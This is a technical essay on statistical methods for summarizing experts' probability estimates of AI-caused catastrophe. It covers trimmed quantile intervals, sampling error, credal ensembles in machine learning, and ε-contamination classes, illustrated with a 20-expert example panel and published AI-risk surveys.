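Good test questions are hard to find for an unprecedented event. They should come from the same field as the real question, and human extinction has no past cases. There would also have to be enough of them to tell very small probabilities apart. Suppose one expert gives 0.1% to each of a long list of unlikely disasters, and another gives 1%. If the second is right and the disasters are independent, the chance that none happens falls below 5% only after about 300 cases, and nobody has a list of 300 comparable disasters with known outcomes.

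Researchers can test experts on short-term AI questions instead. So far, superforecasters and domain experts have done about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, despite their very different views of the long-term risk. Weights based on those results would have favored neither group much. Accuracy over five to eight years may be more revealing. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it will use questions that resolve in 2030 to find out whether the best forecasters over that period hold different views on existential risk.

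## Trimming the range by quantiles

To trim a range, an analyst sorts the answers, drops the same number k from each end and reports the lowest and highest of those that remain. This range is called a trimmed interval, and the share of answers dropped at each end is the trim share. In the example panel, a trim share of 5% means dropping one answer at each end, which removes the answers of 0% and 99% and leaves a range of 0.1% to 70%. Dropping two at each end leaves 0.5% to 40%, and dropping five leaves 2% to 20%. The bounds are quantiles, which are values that a given share of the answers fall below. Survey reports usually call an interval with a trim share of 5% the "middle 90%". The dropped answers stay in the published data.

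### How much protection trimming gives

When an analyst drops the k highest and k lowest of n answers, the top of the trimmed interval is the highest answer left. Raising it to 100% takes k + 1 people who answer 100%, because the analyst drops only k of them. Lowering the bottom to 0% likewise takes k + 1 people who answer 0%, so the breakdown point is (k + 1)/n at both ends.

| Dropped at each end | Trim share | Trimmed interval | Where one changed answer can put the top | Answers of 100% needed to put the top at 100% |
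|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 99% | 70% to 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 70% | 40% to 99% | 2 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.5% to 40% | 30% to 70% | 3 |
| 3 | 15% | 1% to 30% | 25% to 40% | 4 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% to 25% | 20% to 30% | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 2% to 20% | 15% to 25% | 6 |

One person can move a trimmed bound no further than the neighbouring answer in the sorted list. Suppose the three highest answers are 99%, 70% and 40%, and the analyst drops two answers at each end, so the top of the range is 40%. If the expert who said 3% switches to 100%, the analyst drops the 100% and the 99%, and the top becomes 70%. No other answer from this expert would have raised it further, because one new answer among those dropped can push only one old answer back into the range.

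Two experts acting together can raise the top of the range further than one can. If both experts at 5% switched to 100%, the analyst would drop those two answers and keep the 99%, so the top would rise from 40% to 99%. A group of k experts can therefore raise the top as far as the highest answer from outside the group, but no further.

Trimming gives weak protection where the answers are far apart. With one answer dropped at each end, the top of the range is 70% and the next answer up is 99%, so a single person can still raise the top by 29 points. Without the expert who answered 99%, the trimmed top would be 40%, so she raises it by 30 points, slightly more than the 29 points by which she raises the untrimmed top. Dropping two answers at each end reduces her effect to ten points, and dropping five reduces it to five.

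Trimming also avoids some of the problems with zeros. It uses only the order of the answers, so the bottom of the interval is 0.1% whether the analyst leaves the lowest answer at 0% or replaces it with a floor of 0.01% or 0.1%. Sorting by percentage and sorting by odds also give the same order, so the interval doesn't depend on the scale, unlike the outlier rule based on the interquartile range.

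### The surveys after trimming

According to Kauk, the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. Trimming 5% of answers from each end lowers the top from 100% to 70% but leaves the bottom at 0%, because too many answers are at or near 0% for the trim to remove them all. Trimming 25% from each end would probably raise the bottom to 1%.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Trimming less than 38% of answers from the top therefore leaves the upper bound at 10% or higher for every wording.

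For the December 2024 round, the commentator Hanania quotes quartiles of 1% and 25%, with answers going up to 100%. The upper quartile agrees with the figures in Portfolio. Hanania overstates the disagreement in concluding that the field "can't agree on anything", but it is certainly not caused by a few outliers. Even after an analyst drops the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, the two bounds still differ in odds by a factor of 33.

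A narrow trimmed interval isn't necessarily a sign of knowledge. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a factor of about five in odds. Each model's figure was the mean of five runs, which removes some of the scatter before any trimming. More importantly, Kauk thinks the models probably repeat their training data, including published polls of experts, so their answers may be similar because they were trained on the same numbers.

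### Choosing how much to drop, and from which end

Anyone comparing panels of different sizes should drop a fixed share of answers rather than a fixed number. Suppose again that 2% of all experts would answer 99% or more, which gave the raw range a 33% chance of reaching 99% in a panel of 20 and a 98% chance in a panel of 200. If the top 5% of answers are dropped, the range reaches 99% in the panel of 20 only if at least two experts answer that high, which has a probability of 6%. In the panel of 200, at least 11 experts must do so, which has a probability of about 0.3%. With a fixed trim share, a larger panel estimates the same bounds more accurately.

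The trim share has to be large enough to remove the mistaken or exaggerated answers that the analyst expects at either end, but smaller than the smallest group whose view she wants the interval to include. In a panel of 20, each person accounts for 5% of the answers, so an analyst who wants to guard against two faulty answers at one end has to accept that the same trim could remove two sincere dissenters. She should choose the trim share before she sees the answers, because otherwise she can pick the upper bound she likes from six rows of the table.

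The number of answers dropped can differ between the two ends. A regulator who fears underestimating the risk more than overestimating it could drop five answers at the bottom and one at the top, which gives 2% to 70%. But unequal trimming needs a reason that doesn't come from the data. Reporting the shortest interval that contains 16 of the 20 answers, for example, gives a range that depends on how length is measured. In percentage points, the shortest interval is 0% to 25%, which drops the four highest answers and none of the lowest. By the ratio of the odds, it is 0.5% to 40%, the same as with equal trimming. Equal trimming is a sensible default because it doesn't depend on how length is measured.

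Software can undo this protection without anyone noticing. Many programs compute the 5th and 95th percentiles by interpolating between two neighbouring answers instead of dropping whole answers, and they differ in where they place the percentile between the two. For the example panel of 20, a common default puts the 95th percentile at position 0.95 × (n − 1) + 1 = 19.05 in the sorted list, a twentieth of the way from 70% to 99%, which gives 71.5%. Another standard definition uses position 0.95 × (n + 1) = 19.95, which gives 97.6%. Under the second definition, the expert at 99% has nearly as much influence on the top of the range as in the raw range.

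The quartiles of 1.5% and 22.5% used earlier for the outlier rule also come from such a convention, which averages the last answer dropped and the first answer kept. Dropping five whole answers at each end gives 2% and 20%. In a survey with more than a thousand answers, the conventions give nearly the same results, because neighbouring answers are usually the same round number. In a small panel, dropping a whole number of answers is safer. If the trim share doesn't give a whole number, rounding up keeps at least the intended protection. With nine experts and a trim share of 10%, rounding down would drop nobody.

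### The sampling error of a trimmed bound

If the panel is a random sample of a field, its trimmed bounds are estimates of the bounds for the whole field, and with 20 people they are poor ones. Dropping two answers at each end gives a top of 40%. The quantity it estimates is the field's 90th percentile, the value that one expert in ten would exceed. Each panellist has a 10% chance of being above that value, so the probability that exactly j of the 20 are above it is

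C(20, j) × 0.1ʲ × 0.9²⁰⁻ʲ,

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 20.

This is enough to build a confidence interval from the sorted answers, without assuming how opinions in the field are distributed. The fifth-highest answer in the example panel is 25%. It can exceed the field's 90th percentile only if at least five panellists' answers do, which has a probability of 4.3%. The highest answer, 99%, falls below the field's 90th percentile if no panellist is above it, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. So an interval from 25% to 99% has a confidence level of only 84%. To reach 95%, it has to extend to 100%, so the panel's data are compatible with an upper bound anywhere from 25% to 100%.

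The bootstrap, a more familiar method, gives a slightly different result. It draws 20 answers from the panel at random with replacement, recomputes the trimmed upper bound, and repeats this many times. The bound is 70% or more in 32% of these samples and 99% in 8%. The middle 95% of the bounds run from 15% to 99%. The bootstrap can't go above 99% because it only draws answers that someone gave, which makes it unreliable near the extremes of a small panel.

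Trimming more heavily helps somewhat, but the top of the range remains uncertain. With five answers dropped at each end, the top is 20%, with a 96% confidence interval of 10% to 70%. A larger panel helps more. If 10% of answers are trimmed from each end, a panel needs at least 36 people to keep the chance that all their answers fall below the field's true upper bound under 2.5%. If 5% are trimmed, it needs at least 72.

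The sampling error in the surveys is about the size of the gap between two round numbers. In the later round, 26% of 1,489 people answered 25% or more, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 24% to 28%. If the true share is just under 25%, the upper quartile drops to the next popular answer, probably 20%.

All of this assumes that the 20 experts were sampled at random. If someone picked them by hand, there is no well-defined field for them to represent, and the calculation shows only how far the bounds could vary through chance.

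### Minorities close to the trim share

A minority with extreme answers is dropped entirely if it is slightly smaller than the trim share, but sets the bound if it is slightly larger. Suppose the expert at 70% had also answered 99%. An analyst who drops two answers at each end would drop both, and the top would still be 40%. If the expert at 40% then switched to 99%, one of the three 99% answers would remain after trimming, and the top would rise by 59 points to 99%. The rule about neighbouring answers still holds, because once two people have said 99%, the next answer above 40% is 99%.

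Surveying more experts doesn't necessarily make the trimmed upper bound more stable. If 10% of a field would answer 99% and everyone else would answer less, a panel of 20 has a 32% chance of including three or more of the 99% answers. Trimming the top 10% removes only two, so the upper bound would still be 99%. In a panel of 200, the chance that the upper bound stays at 99% after trimming is 44%. Two honest teams could survey the same field, trim in the same way and publish upper bounds of, say, 30% and 99%.

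The analyst can check whether this is a danger by computing the interval for several trim shares. In the example panel, the top falls from 99% to 70%, 40%, 30%, 25% and 20% as the analyst drops more answers, with no large drop after the first two steps. If the experts at 70% and 40% had both said 99%, the top would stay at 99% for the first two steps and fall to 30% at the third. A large drop that comes only after several steps suggests that a group of experts, rather than one eccentric, holds the high view.

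### Trimming one outcome at a time

For a single yes-or-no event, trimming the same number of answers from each end gives consistent intervals for the event and its opposite. The two people who give the highest probabilities of catastrophe also give the lowest probabilities of no catastrophe, so an interval of 0.5% to 40% for catastrophe corresponds to 60% to 99.5% for no catastrophe. If the analyst trims different numbers from the two ends, she has to swap those numbers for the opposite event. If she instead drops one answer at the bottom and five at the top for both events, she gets an upper probability of 20% for catastrophe and a lower probability of 30% for no catastrophe, though these two should add up to 100%.

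With several outcomes, even equal trimming can fail completely. Suppose exactly one of ten outcomes will happen, and each of ten experts is certain of a different one. Each outcome then gets 100% from one expert and 0% from the other nine. Dropping the highest and lowest answers removes the 100% and one of the zeros, so the upper bound is 0% for every outcome, even though one of them has to happen.

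No probability distribution fits inside these bounds. When outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover all possibilities, their upper bounds must add up to at least 100% and their lower bounds to at most 100%. Someone who acted on upper bounds of 0% would be willing to sell a ticket on each of the ten outcomes for one cent, with each ticket paying one euro if its outcome happened. She would collect ten cents, pay out one euro and lose 90 cents whichever outcome happened.

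A credal set built from the raw range can't be empty, because it always contains the original predictions. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) give each outcome an interval from the lowest to the highest probability in a group of predictions, and call the set of all distributions that stay within these intervals a box credal set. With three or more outcomes, it may also contain distributions that no weighted average of the predictions produces, so it can be larger than the predictions' convex hull.

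After trimming, there may be no probability distribution that fits within all the bounds, but a simple count can sometimes rule this out. If the analyst drops up to k answers at each end for each of m outcomes, at most 2km experts lose an answer. If the panel has more than 2km experts, at least one keeps all her answers, and those answers form a distribution that fits within every bound. The AI Impacts question on the long-run effect of AI has five outcomes. With a panel of 20, dropping one answer at each end affects at most ten experts, so the bounds are certain to be compatible. Dropping two at each end could affect all 20, so the count would no longer guarantee compatibility.

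### Dropping whole experts by distance

A more thorough fix is to drop experts instead of single answers. The analyst computes a centre, such as the average of all the experts' distributions, and measures each expert's distance from it, commonly as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all the outcomes. She then drops a fixed share of the experts, those furthest from the centre, and takes the lowest and highest remaining probabilities for each outcome as the bounds. The remaining experts' distributions all fit inside these bounds, so the bounds are always consistent with one another.

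When the ten experts are each certain of a different outcome, their average gives every outcome 10%. Each expert is 90 percentage points away from that average, so there is no reason to drop any particular one. If the analyst drops two anyway, eight outcomes get an upper bound of 100% and two get 0%. These bounds are coherent, but which outcomes get 0% depends on how she broke the tie, so it would be better to keep all the experts tied at the cutoff.

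Using distance also requires the analyst to choose a scale, a choice that isn't needed for sorting. The table shows the effect of dropping four of the 20 answers in the example panel.

| How the analyst chooses the four answers | Answers dropped | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Two from each end | 0%, 0.1%, 70%, 99% | 0.5% to 40% |
| Furthest from the median, in percentage points | 30%, 40%, 70%, 99% | 0% to 25% |
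| Furthest from the mean, in percentage points | 0%, 40%, 70%, 99% | 0.1% to 30% |
| Furthest from the median, in the logarithm of the odds | 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 99% | 1% to 70% |

Each version drops the same share of the panel, but the top of the resulting range varies from 25% to 70%. Trimming by distance from the median on a percentage scale removes mostly pessimists, because nobody can be more than ten points below a median of 10%. On a log-odds scale, it removes mostly optimists. Trimming from both ends is therefore better for a single event. Trimming by distance is worth the extra assumptions only when the survey covers several linked outcomes and the bounds have to be consistent with each other.

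### Trimming in machine learning

Machine learning researchers face a similar problem with ensembles, groups of models trained for the same task. When several neural networks classify an image, a single outlier can widen the range of their probabilities. Credal ensembling, a method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, discards the models whose predictions are farthest from a central one. A setting called α controls how much the method discards, and Wang and colleagues say its purpose is to keep the credal sets from becoming too large.

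Wang and colleagues' own method, CreDRO, doesn't trim. Its bounds are the lowest and highest probabilities that any network gives. They object that the networks in most ensembles differ only in their random starting values, so the disagreement among them mainly reflects chance in training. They train each network on a different assumption about how far future data will depart from the training data. One network learns from all the examples, and others concentrate on the examples with the largest errors, down to the worst half of each batch. CreDRO did better than earlier credal methods in tests on recognising unfamiliar inputs and on deciding when to withhold a medical classification. This shows that untrimmed bounds can be useful when networks disagree for informative reasons, but not that trimming is harmful, because CreDRO also trained its networks differently.

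*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods. In one test, a classifier could decline to label some ImageNet images and was scored on its accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. Some of the methods that beat it use credal sets and others represent uncertainty differently, so Hofman and colleagues infer that how one builds the ensemble matters more than how one represents its uncertainty. For expert surveys, this would suggest paying more attention to who is on the panel than to the exact trim share.

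These results apply only loosely to AI catastrophe. Researchers can test a classifier on thousands of labeled images, try several trim shares and keep the one that works best, but nobody can do that for an event that happens once or never. A method also scores better when it is more uncertain about the images it gets wrong, which is different from giving an interval that contains the true probability. And experts usually disagree because they hold different assumptions, while the networks differ only in their starting values, so there is less reason to treat the experts' most extreme answers as noise.

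*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting quantities rather than classes. The method starts with many plausible versions of a model, each of which gives an interval for the quantity. With 1,000 versions and a trimming level γ of 10%, it would discard the 50 lowest lower ends and the 50 highest upper ends, then use the lowest lower end and the highest upper end that remain. It then checks the resulting interval against known outcomes. A survey team could trim intervals this way if its experts gave them instead of single numbers.

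Next, the method measures how far each held-out outcome lies outside its trimmed interval, with negative values for outcomes inside. If there are 99 such outcomes and the aim is to cover 90% of new cases, it takes the 90th-smallest of these distances and moves both ends of every interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative. As long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, the final intervals cover at least 90% of them on average. This guarantee comes entirely from the adjustment and would hold for any trimming level, so the fact that CREDO meets its target is not evidence that trimmed bounds are reliable without the adjustment. Bounds on the probability of human extinction can't be adjusted this way because there are no held-out outcomes.

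CREDO also trims less where data are scarce, because a model is more likely to be overconfident there. The same reasoning would favour trimming only a small share of a panel's estimates for unprecedented events, where evidence is scarcest.

In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) exclude a distribution only if it fits the data badly, regardless of its position or its distance from the others. They divide the probability it gives to the observed data by the highest probability that any candidate gives, and keep it if the ratio is above a cutoff. Suppose a machine has run ten independent trials without an accident. A candidate that puts the risk at 1% per trial gives that record a probability of 90%, one at 30% gives it less than 3%, and the best candidate, at 0%, gives it 100%. With a cutoff of 0.1, the interval runs from 0% to about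 21%. Before the first trial, all candidates fit the data equally well, so the interval runs from 0% to 100%. The rule therefore can't narrow the range of opinions about an event with no record.

There is more evidence for trimming when the aim is a single number. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl tested trimmed opinion pools, which average the forecasts left after trimming, on surveys of professional economic forecasters in the United States and Europe, and found that they can outperform the plain average. They recommend dropping forecasts at the extremes when the plain average is too cautious, and some from the middle when it is overconfident. For the example panel, dropping one, two or five answers at each end lowers the mean from 17.8% to 14.3%, 11.7% or 9.0%. A trimmed mean may well be a better forecast than 17.8%, but that wouldn't make the true probability any more likely to lie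 between the trimmed bounds.

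## Building a contamination class around a central estimate

A reader who wants to decide what to believe, rather than summarize the experts' answers, can use an ε-contamination class instead of trimming. It turns her doubt about one central estimate into a lower and an upper bound.

### From faulty measurements to doubtful priors

The idea comes from work on measurement errors. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber considered measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, while a share ε of them comes from an unknown source, such as a misread dial. He described the whole collection with the formula

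(1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the normal distribution and H is the unknown one. Even a small ε can spoil an average. Suppose 95% of the measurements have a variance of 1, and the other 5% scatter around the same value with a variance of 100. The variance of the mixture is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so a scientist needs almost six times as many measurements to get an equally precise average. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

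Bayesian statisticians later applied the formula to priors, the probabilities a person holds before seeing new evidence. Nobody can state a prior without error, especially in a limited time, and Basili (2018), in *Aggregation of experts’ opinions and conditional consensus opinion*, gives this as a main reason for the robust approach. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the class of all distributions of the form

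π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq, with q in an allowed class Q.

Here π₀ is the central distribution, which the analyst would use if she had no doubts about it. The contamination q is another distribution, which gets the remaining weight. Q is the set of contaminations she will consider, and ε, between 0 and 1, is the amount of error in π₀ that she thinks possible. Each q in Q produces one π, and the class is the set of all these π. Peña and Zamar (1993), in *On Bayesian Robustness*, describe the class as widely used and let Q depend on the problem. Berger and Berliner let Q contain every distribution in one version and restrict its shape in others.

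The meaning of ε changed when the formula moved from data to priors. For Huber, it was the share of bad measurements. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* that, for a prior, ε can be read as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. If a reader builds a class around the median of a 20-expert panel with ε = 0.1, she gives 90% of the weight to the median and leaves the other 10% open, without assuming that two of the experts are wrong.

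The method is still in use. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks*, a 2025 paper, describes it as a way of adding uncertainty to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Theorists of imprecise probability, including Destercke and Dubois in *Special Cases*, also call it the linear-vacuous model because it mixes a precise distribution with complete ignorance.

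### The bounds for one event

Suppose the central distribution gives catastrophe the probability p₀ and the contamination gives it t. The mixture then gives it

(1 − ε)p₀ + εt.

If Q contains every distribution, t can be anything from 0 to 1. The mixture's probability rises with t, so the two ends give the bounds:

lower probability = (1 − ε)p₀

upper probability = (1 − ε)p₀ + ε.

The upper and lower bounds differ by ε, whatever the central estimate. With p₀ set to the example panel's median of 10%, the range is 9% to 19% for ε = 0.1 and 8% to 28% for ε = 0.2.

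The interval extends εp₀ below the central estimate and ε(1 − p₀) above it. With ε = 0.1 and a central estimate of 10%, that is one percentage point below and nine above. The imbalance grows as the central estimate shrinks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement, the median sceptic began at 0.1%. A class with ε = 0.1 around that figure runs from 0.09% to 10.09%. Almost all of the upper bound comes from ε, so it would hardly change if the median sceptic had begun at 0.001%.

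Only five of the panel's 20 answers fall inside the class's interval of 9% to 19%. Nine experts answered less than 9%, and six answered more than 19%. Sceptics may object to the lower bound in particular, since it can't be less than 90% of the median when ε = 0.1. But the interval shows the probabilities open to a reader who gives the median 90% of the weight, not the spread of the panel's answers. Such a reader can't go below 9%, however sceptical the rest of her belief is.

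With several outcomes, the class avoids the inconsistent bounds that trimming can produce, because it always contains π₀ and so can't be empty. *Linear Vacuous Mixtures*, part of the documentation for the improb software package, has an example with three outcomes whose central probabilities are 20%, 30% and 50%. With ε = 0.1, their lower bounds are 18%, 27% and 45%, and adding ten points to each gives upper bounds of 28%, 37% and 55%. The lower bounds add up to 90% and the upper bounds to 120%, so probabilities within these bounds can add up to 100%.

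To find these bounds, the analyst only has to check the mixtures in which q is certain of a single outcome. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains that the class is the convex hull of those mixtures. Three outcomes need three mixtures, and the five outcomes in the AI Impacts question on the long-run effect of AI would need five. According to *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024), the lower probabilities also determine the whole class. The formula (1 − ε)p₀ gives the lower probability of every event except the certain one, that some outcome will happen, for which it would give 90% instead of the correct 100%.

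The same reasoning gives bounds on an average payoff or loss. In improb's example, the three outcomes pay 3, 2 and 1 units. The central distribution has an average payoff of 1.7. Putting the contamination entirely on the worst or best outcome gives

0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.63 and 0.9 × 1.7 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.83.

If losses have no upper limit, a contamination with a tenth of the weight can make the worst average loss infinite, so every decision looks equally bad. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating from data a region that contains most of the probability and letting q range only over that region. They bound the losses outside it separately. In their tests on inventory planning, house prices and the classification of online comments, this led to better decisions on new data than several standard methods. The bounds on the chance of catastrophe don't need this fix, because a probability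 can't exceed 100%. A planner who multiplies that chance by a loss with no upper limit does need it, but she has no past catastrophes from which to estimate the region.

### Choosing the centre

An outlier can still move the bounds by shifting the central estimate, p₀. The formulas multiply p₀ by 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1 both bounds move 0.9 percentage points for every percentage point that p₀ moves.

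The table shows four possible centres for the example panel. Each class has ε = 0.1 and allows any contamination.

| Centre | Value | Class | Class without the 99% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 9% to 19% | 9% to 19% |
| Mean after dropping two answers at each end | 11.7% | 10.5% to 20.5% | 8.9% to 18.9% |
| Mean | 17.8% | 16.0% to 26.0% | 12.2% to 22.2% |
| Midpoint of the raw range | 49.5% | 44.6% to 54.6% | 31.5% to 41.5% |

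One expert can lower the median only as far as 7.5% and can't raise it, so the class around the median could at worst become 6.75% to 16.75%. The mean moves by 1/n of any change in one answer, so in a panel of 20, one expert can move the bounds of the class around the mean by up to 4.5 points.

The median is sometimes less stable than the mean. Suppose ten experts answer 1% and ten answer 50%, so the median is 25.5%. If one expert switches from 1% to 50%, the median jumps to 50% and the bounds of a class around it with ε = 0.1 rise by 22 points, while the mean and its bounds rise by less than 2.5 points. The median in the AI Impacts surveys doubled between the last two rounds. With the same ε, a class around it would have moved from 4.5%–14.5% to 9%–19%, and a class around the mean only from 14.6%–24.6% to 16.5%–26.5%.

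The mean also has an advantage when there are several outcomes, because π₀ has to be a proper distribution. An average of the experts' distributions always adds up to 100%, but the medians of the separate outcomes may not. If ten experts are each certain of a different outcome, the median probability of every outcome is 0%, and ten zeros can't be rescaled into a distribution. The mean gives each outcome 10%, and contaminating it with ε = 0.1 gives each a range of 9% to 19%.

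The geometric mean of the odds would be a poor centre for the example panel because the single answer of 0% makes the mean zero, so the class would run from 0% to 10%.

The last row of the table comes from a more geometrical idea of a centre. The Steiner point of a convex set with corners is an average of the corners that gives sharper corners more weight. An interval has just two corners, which count equally, so its Steiner point is the midpoint. Basili computes the point from lower probabilities, and for a yes-or-no event the calculation reduces to

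½ × [lower probability of the event + (1 − lower probability of its opposite)].

For the example panel this is ½ × [0 + (1 − 0.01)] = 49.5%, although 18 of the 20 experts gave less. The two outermost answers alone determine this centre, and if either one changes, the centre moves by half as much. Using this centre therefore brings back much of the problem that the class was meant to solve.

In *Aggregation of coherent experts opinion*, Basili and Chateauneuf (2013) ask each expert for an interval and take the Steiner point of the part that all the intervals share, rather than of the raw range. If three experts answer 2%–20%, 5%–40% and 1%–15%, the shared part is 5% to 15% and its centre is 10%. An outlier is still a problem, because a fourth expert who answers 60%–99% would leave no shared part. Basili and Chateauneuf would then ask the experts to widen their intervals. If experts answer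 with single numbers, as in most surveys of AI risk, there is a shared part only if they all give the same number.

An analyst can also take the centre from outside the panel, for example from an earlier survey. None of the current respondents can then move it, but their answers don't improve it either, and the reader has to trust the earlier survey more.

### Letting the panel limit the contamination

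A class that allows any contamination uses only the panel's central estimate. If all seven experts above 10% had answered 11%, or all seven had answered 100%, the median would still be 10% and the class would still run from 9% to 19%. Many readers would want the range to change if a third of the panel were nearly certain of disaster.

One way to take those answers into account is to let q range only over the panel's own convex hull, which for one event is the interval from the lowest answer to the highest. The value t in the mixture then has to be between those two answers, and the bounds become

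lower probability = (1 − ε)p₀ + ε × lowest answer

upper probability = (1 − ε)p₀ + ε × highest answer.

With the median as the centre and ε = 0.1, the example panel's lower bound is 9% + 0.1 × 0% = 9% and its upper bound is 9% + 0.1 × 99% = 18.9%. With ε = 0.2, the range is 8% to 27.8%. These figures are close to the earlier ones because the panel's raw range covers almost every possible probability. The difference is larger for three experts who answer 2%, 10% and 40%. With ε = 0.1, arbitrary contamination gives a range of 9% to 19%, while contamination limited to the range of their answers gives 9.2% to 13%.

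The width of the restricted class is ε times the width of the raw range, so it depends on how much the experts disagree. If all 20 had answered 10%, the restricted class would shrink to the single value 10%, while the unrestricted class would still run from 9% to 19%. Restricting q therefore makes sense for a reader who believes the truth lies somewhere between the experts' lowest and highest answers. A reader who thinks the whole field might share a mistake should allow contaminations outside that range.

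Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, arrive at a range of this form from a theory of choice. They assume that a decision maker knows only that the true probabilities lie in some set P. From axioms about how she ranks her options, they derive that she acts on the worst case in a smaller set,

(1 − ε){s(P)} + εP,

where s(P) is the Steiner point. This is the original set shrunk towards its centre. In their theory ε measures how much she dislikes imprecise information. At ε = 0 she acts on the centre alone, and at ε = 1 she prepares for the worst case in the whole of P. For the example panel with ε = 0.1, the shrunken set would run from 44.6% to 54.5%, because its centre is the midpoint of the raw range. The theory suits a case such as an urn with a known number of balls in unknown colours, where the limits of P are facts. Two respondents' answers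 are much weaker grounds for limits, which is a good reason to keep the formula's shape but use the median as the centre.

### The cap on an outlier's influence

If the centre p₀ is fixed, an expert who changes her answer can move either bound of the restricted class by at most ε times that change. The upper bound is (1 − ε)p₀ + εM, where M is the highest answer in the panel. If one expert changes her answer by d points, M changes by at most d. If she raises her answer above everyone else's, M rises by d or less. If she had the highest answer and lowers it, M falls only to her new answer or the next expert's, whichever is higher. The upper bound therefore moves by at most εd. The same argument applies to the lowest answer and the lower bound.

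Withdrawing an answer has a similar effect. If the expert at 99% leaves the panel, the median stays at 10% and the top of the raw range falls by 29 points, to the next-highest answer of 70%. With ε = 0.1, the top of the class falls by only 2.9 points, from 18.9% to 16%, so her influence on it is a tenth of her influence on the top of the raw range.

The cap also limits the effect of exaggeration. If the expert at 99% had answered 100%, the upper bound would be 19% instead of 18.9%. For the upper bound to reach 100%, at least 11 experts would have to answer 100%, because the median has to reach 100% too.

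If the centre depends on the panel, the analyst has to add its movement:

change in a bound ≤ (1 − ε) × change in the centre + ε × change in the answer.

When the centre is the mean of n answers, changing one answer moves the centre by 1/n of that change. For 20 experts and ε = 0.1, one answer can move a bound by at most 0.9/20 + 0.1 = 14.5% of its own change. The median has no such fixed share, because how far it moves depends on the gaps between the middle answers. Suppose the expert at 99% changes her answer to 0%. The median falls to 7.5% and the highest answer to 70%, so the upper bound of the class around the median falls from 18.9% to 13.75%. The upper bound of the class around the mean falls from 25.9% to 18.6%.

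This protection limits the change in percentage points, but the odds can still change greatly. If a panel of sceptics has a median of 0.1% and a highest answer of 1%, and ε = 0.1, the restricted class has an upper bound of 0.09% + 0.1% = 0.19%. If one more expert joins and answers 99%, and the median stays the same, the upper bound becomes 0.09% + 9.9% = 9.99%. The increase is less than ten points, as the cap requires, but the odds are 58 times as high. When most of a panel's answers are below 1%, one pessimist can still effectively determine the upper bound. To prevent this, the analyst would need a much smaller ε or a stricter limit on q, such as the trimmed interval.

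### Discounting the experts one by one

Doubting each expert separately does not narrow the range, though it might seem fairer than doubting a central estimate. Under this approach, an analyst contaminates every answer and takes the union of the resulting intervals. An answer of x becomes the interval from (1 − ε)x to (1 − ε)x + ε. With ε = 0.1, the expert at 0% contributes 0% to 10%, and the expert at 99% contributes 89.1% to 99.1%. The union of all 20 intervals runs from 0% to 99.1%, which is slightly wider than the raw range.

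This method cannot narrow the range, whatever the value of ε. The union's upper bound is the highest answer moved part of the way towards 100%, and its lower bound is the lowest answer moved part of the way towards zero. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016) shows more generally that contaminating a set of distributions with complete ignorance moves the set by ε times its distance from complete ignorance. With ε = 0.1, the example panel's upper bound, which is one point below 100%, rises by a tenth of a point. For three experts who answer 2%, 10% and 40%, the range widens from 2%–40% to 1.8%–46%.

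The outlier also keeps most of her influence. Removing her 99% answer lowers the top of the union from 99.1% to 73%. This 26.1-point drop is 90% of the drop in the raw range, compared with 10% when a fixed centre is contaminated within the hull.

Giving the outlier a larger ε widens the union further. Suppose the analyst trusts the expert at 99% so little that she sets ε to 0.9 for that expert alone. The expert's interval becomes 9.9% to 99.9%, and the top of the union rises to 99.9%. If the analyst doesn't trust an expert at all, that expert's interval runs from 0% to 100%, and so does the union. This happens because an unreliable expert's estimate rules out few probabilities, and the union includes every probability in any expert's interval.

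Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, use nearly this construction for a purpose it suits better. They consider a model trained on several data sets from different conditions, such as images from different hospitals. They fit a distribution to each data set, contaminate each distribution with its own share εᵢ, and take the convex hull of the results. The lower probability of an event is the smallest of the values (1 − εᵢ)Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the event's probability under the i-th fitted distribution. They want the set to contain the distribution behind the next, unseen data set, which may resemble any of the earlier ones or match none exactly. A wide set serves that aim, but it does not limit the influence of one unusual source.

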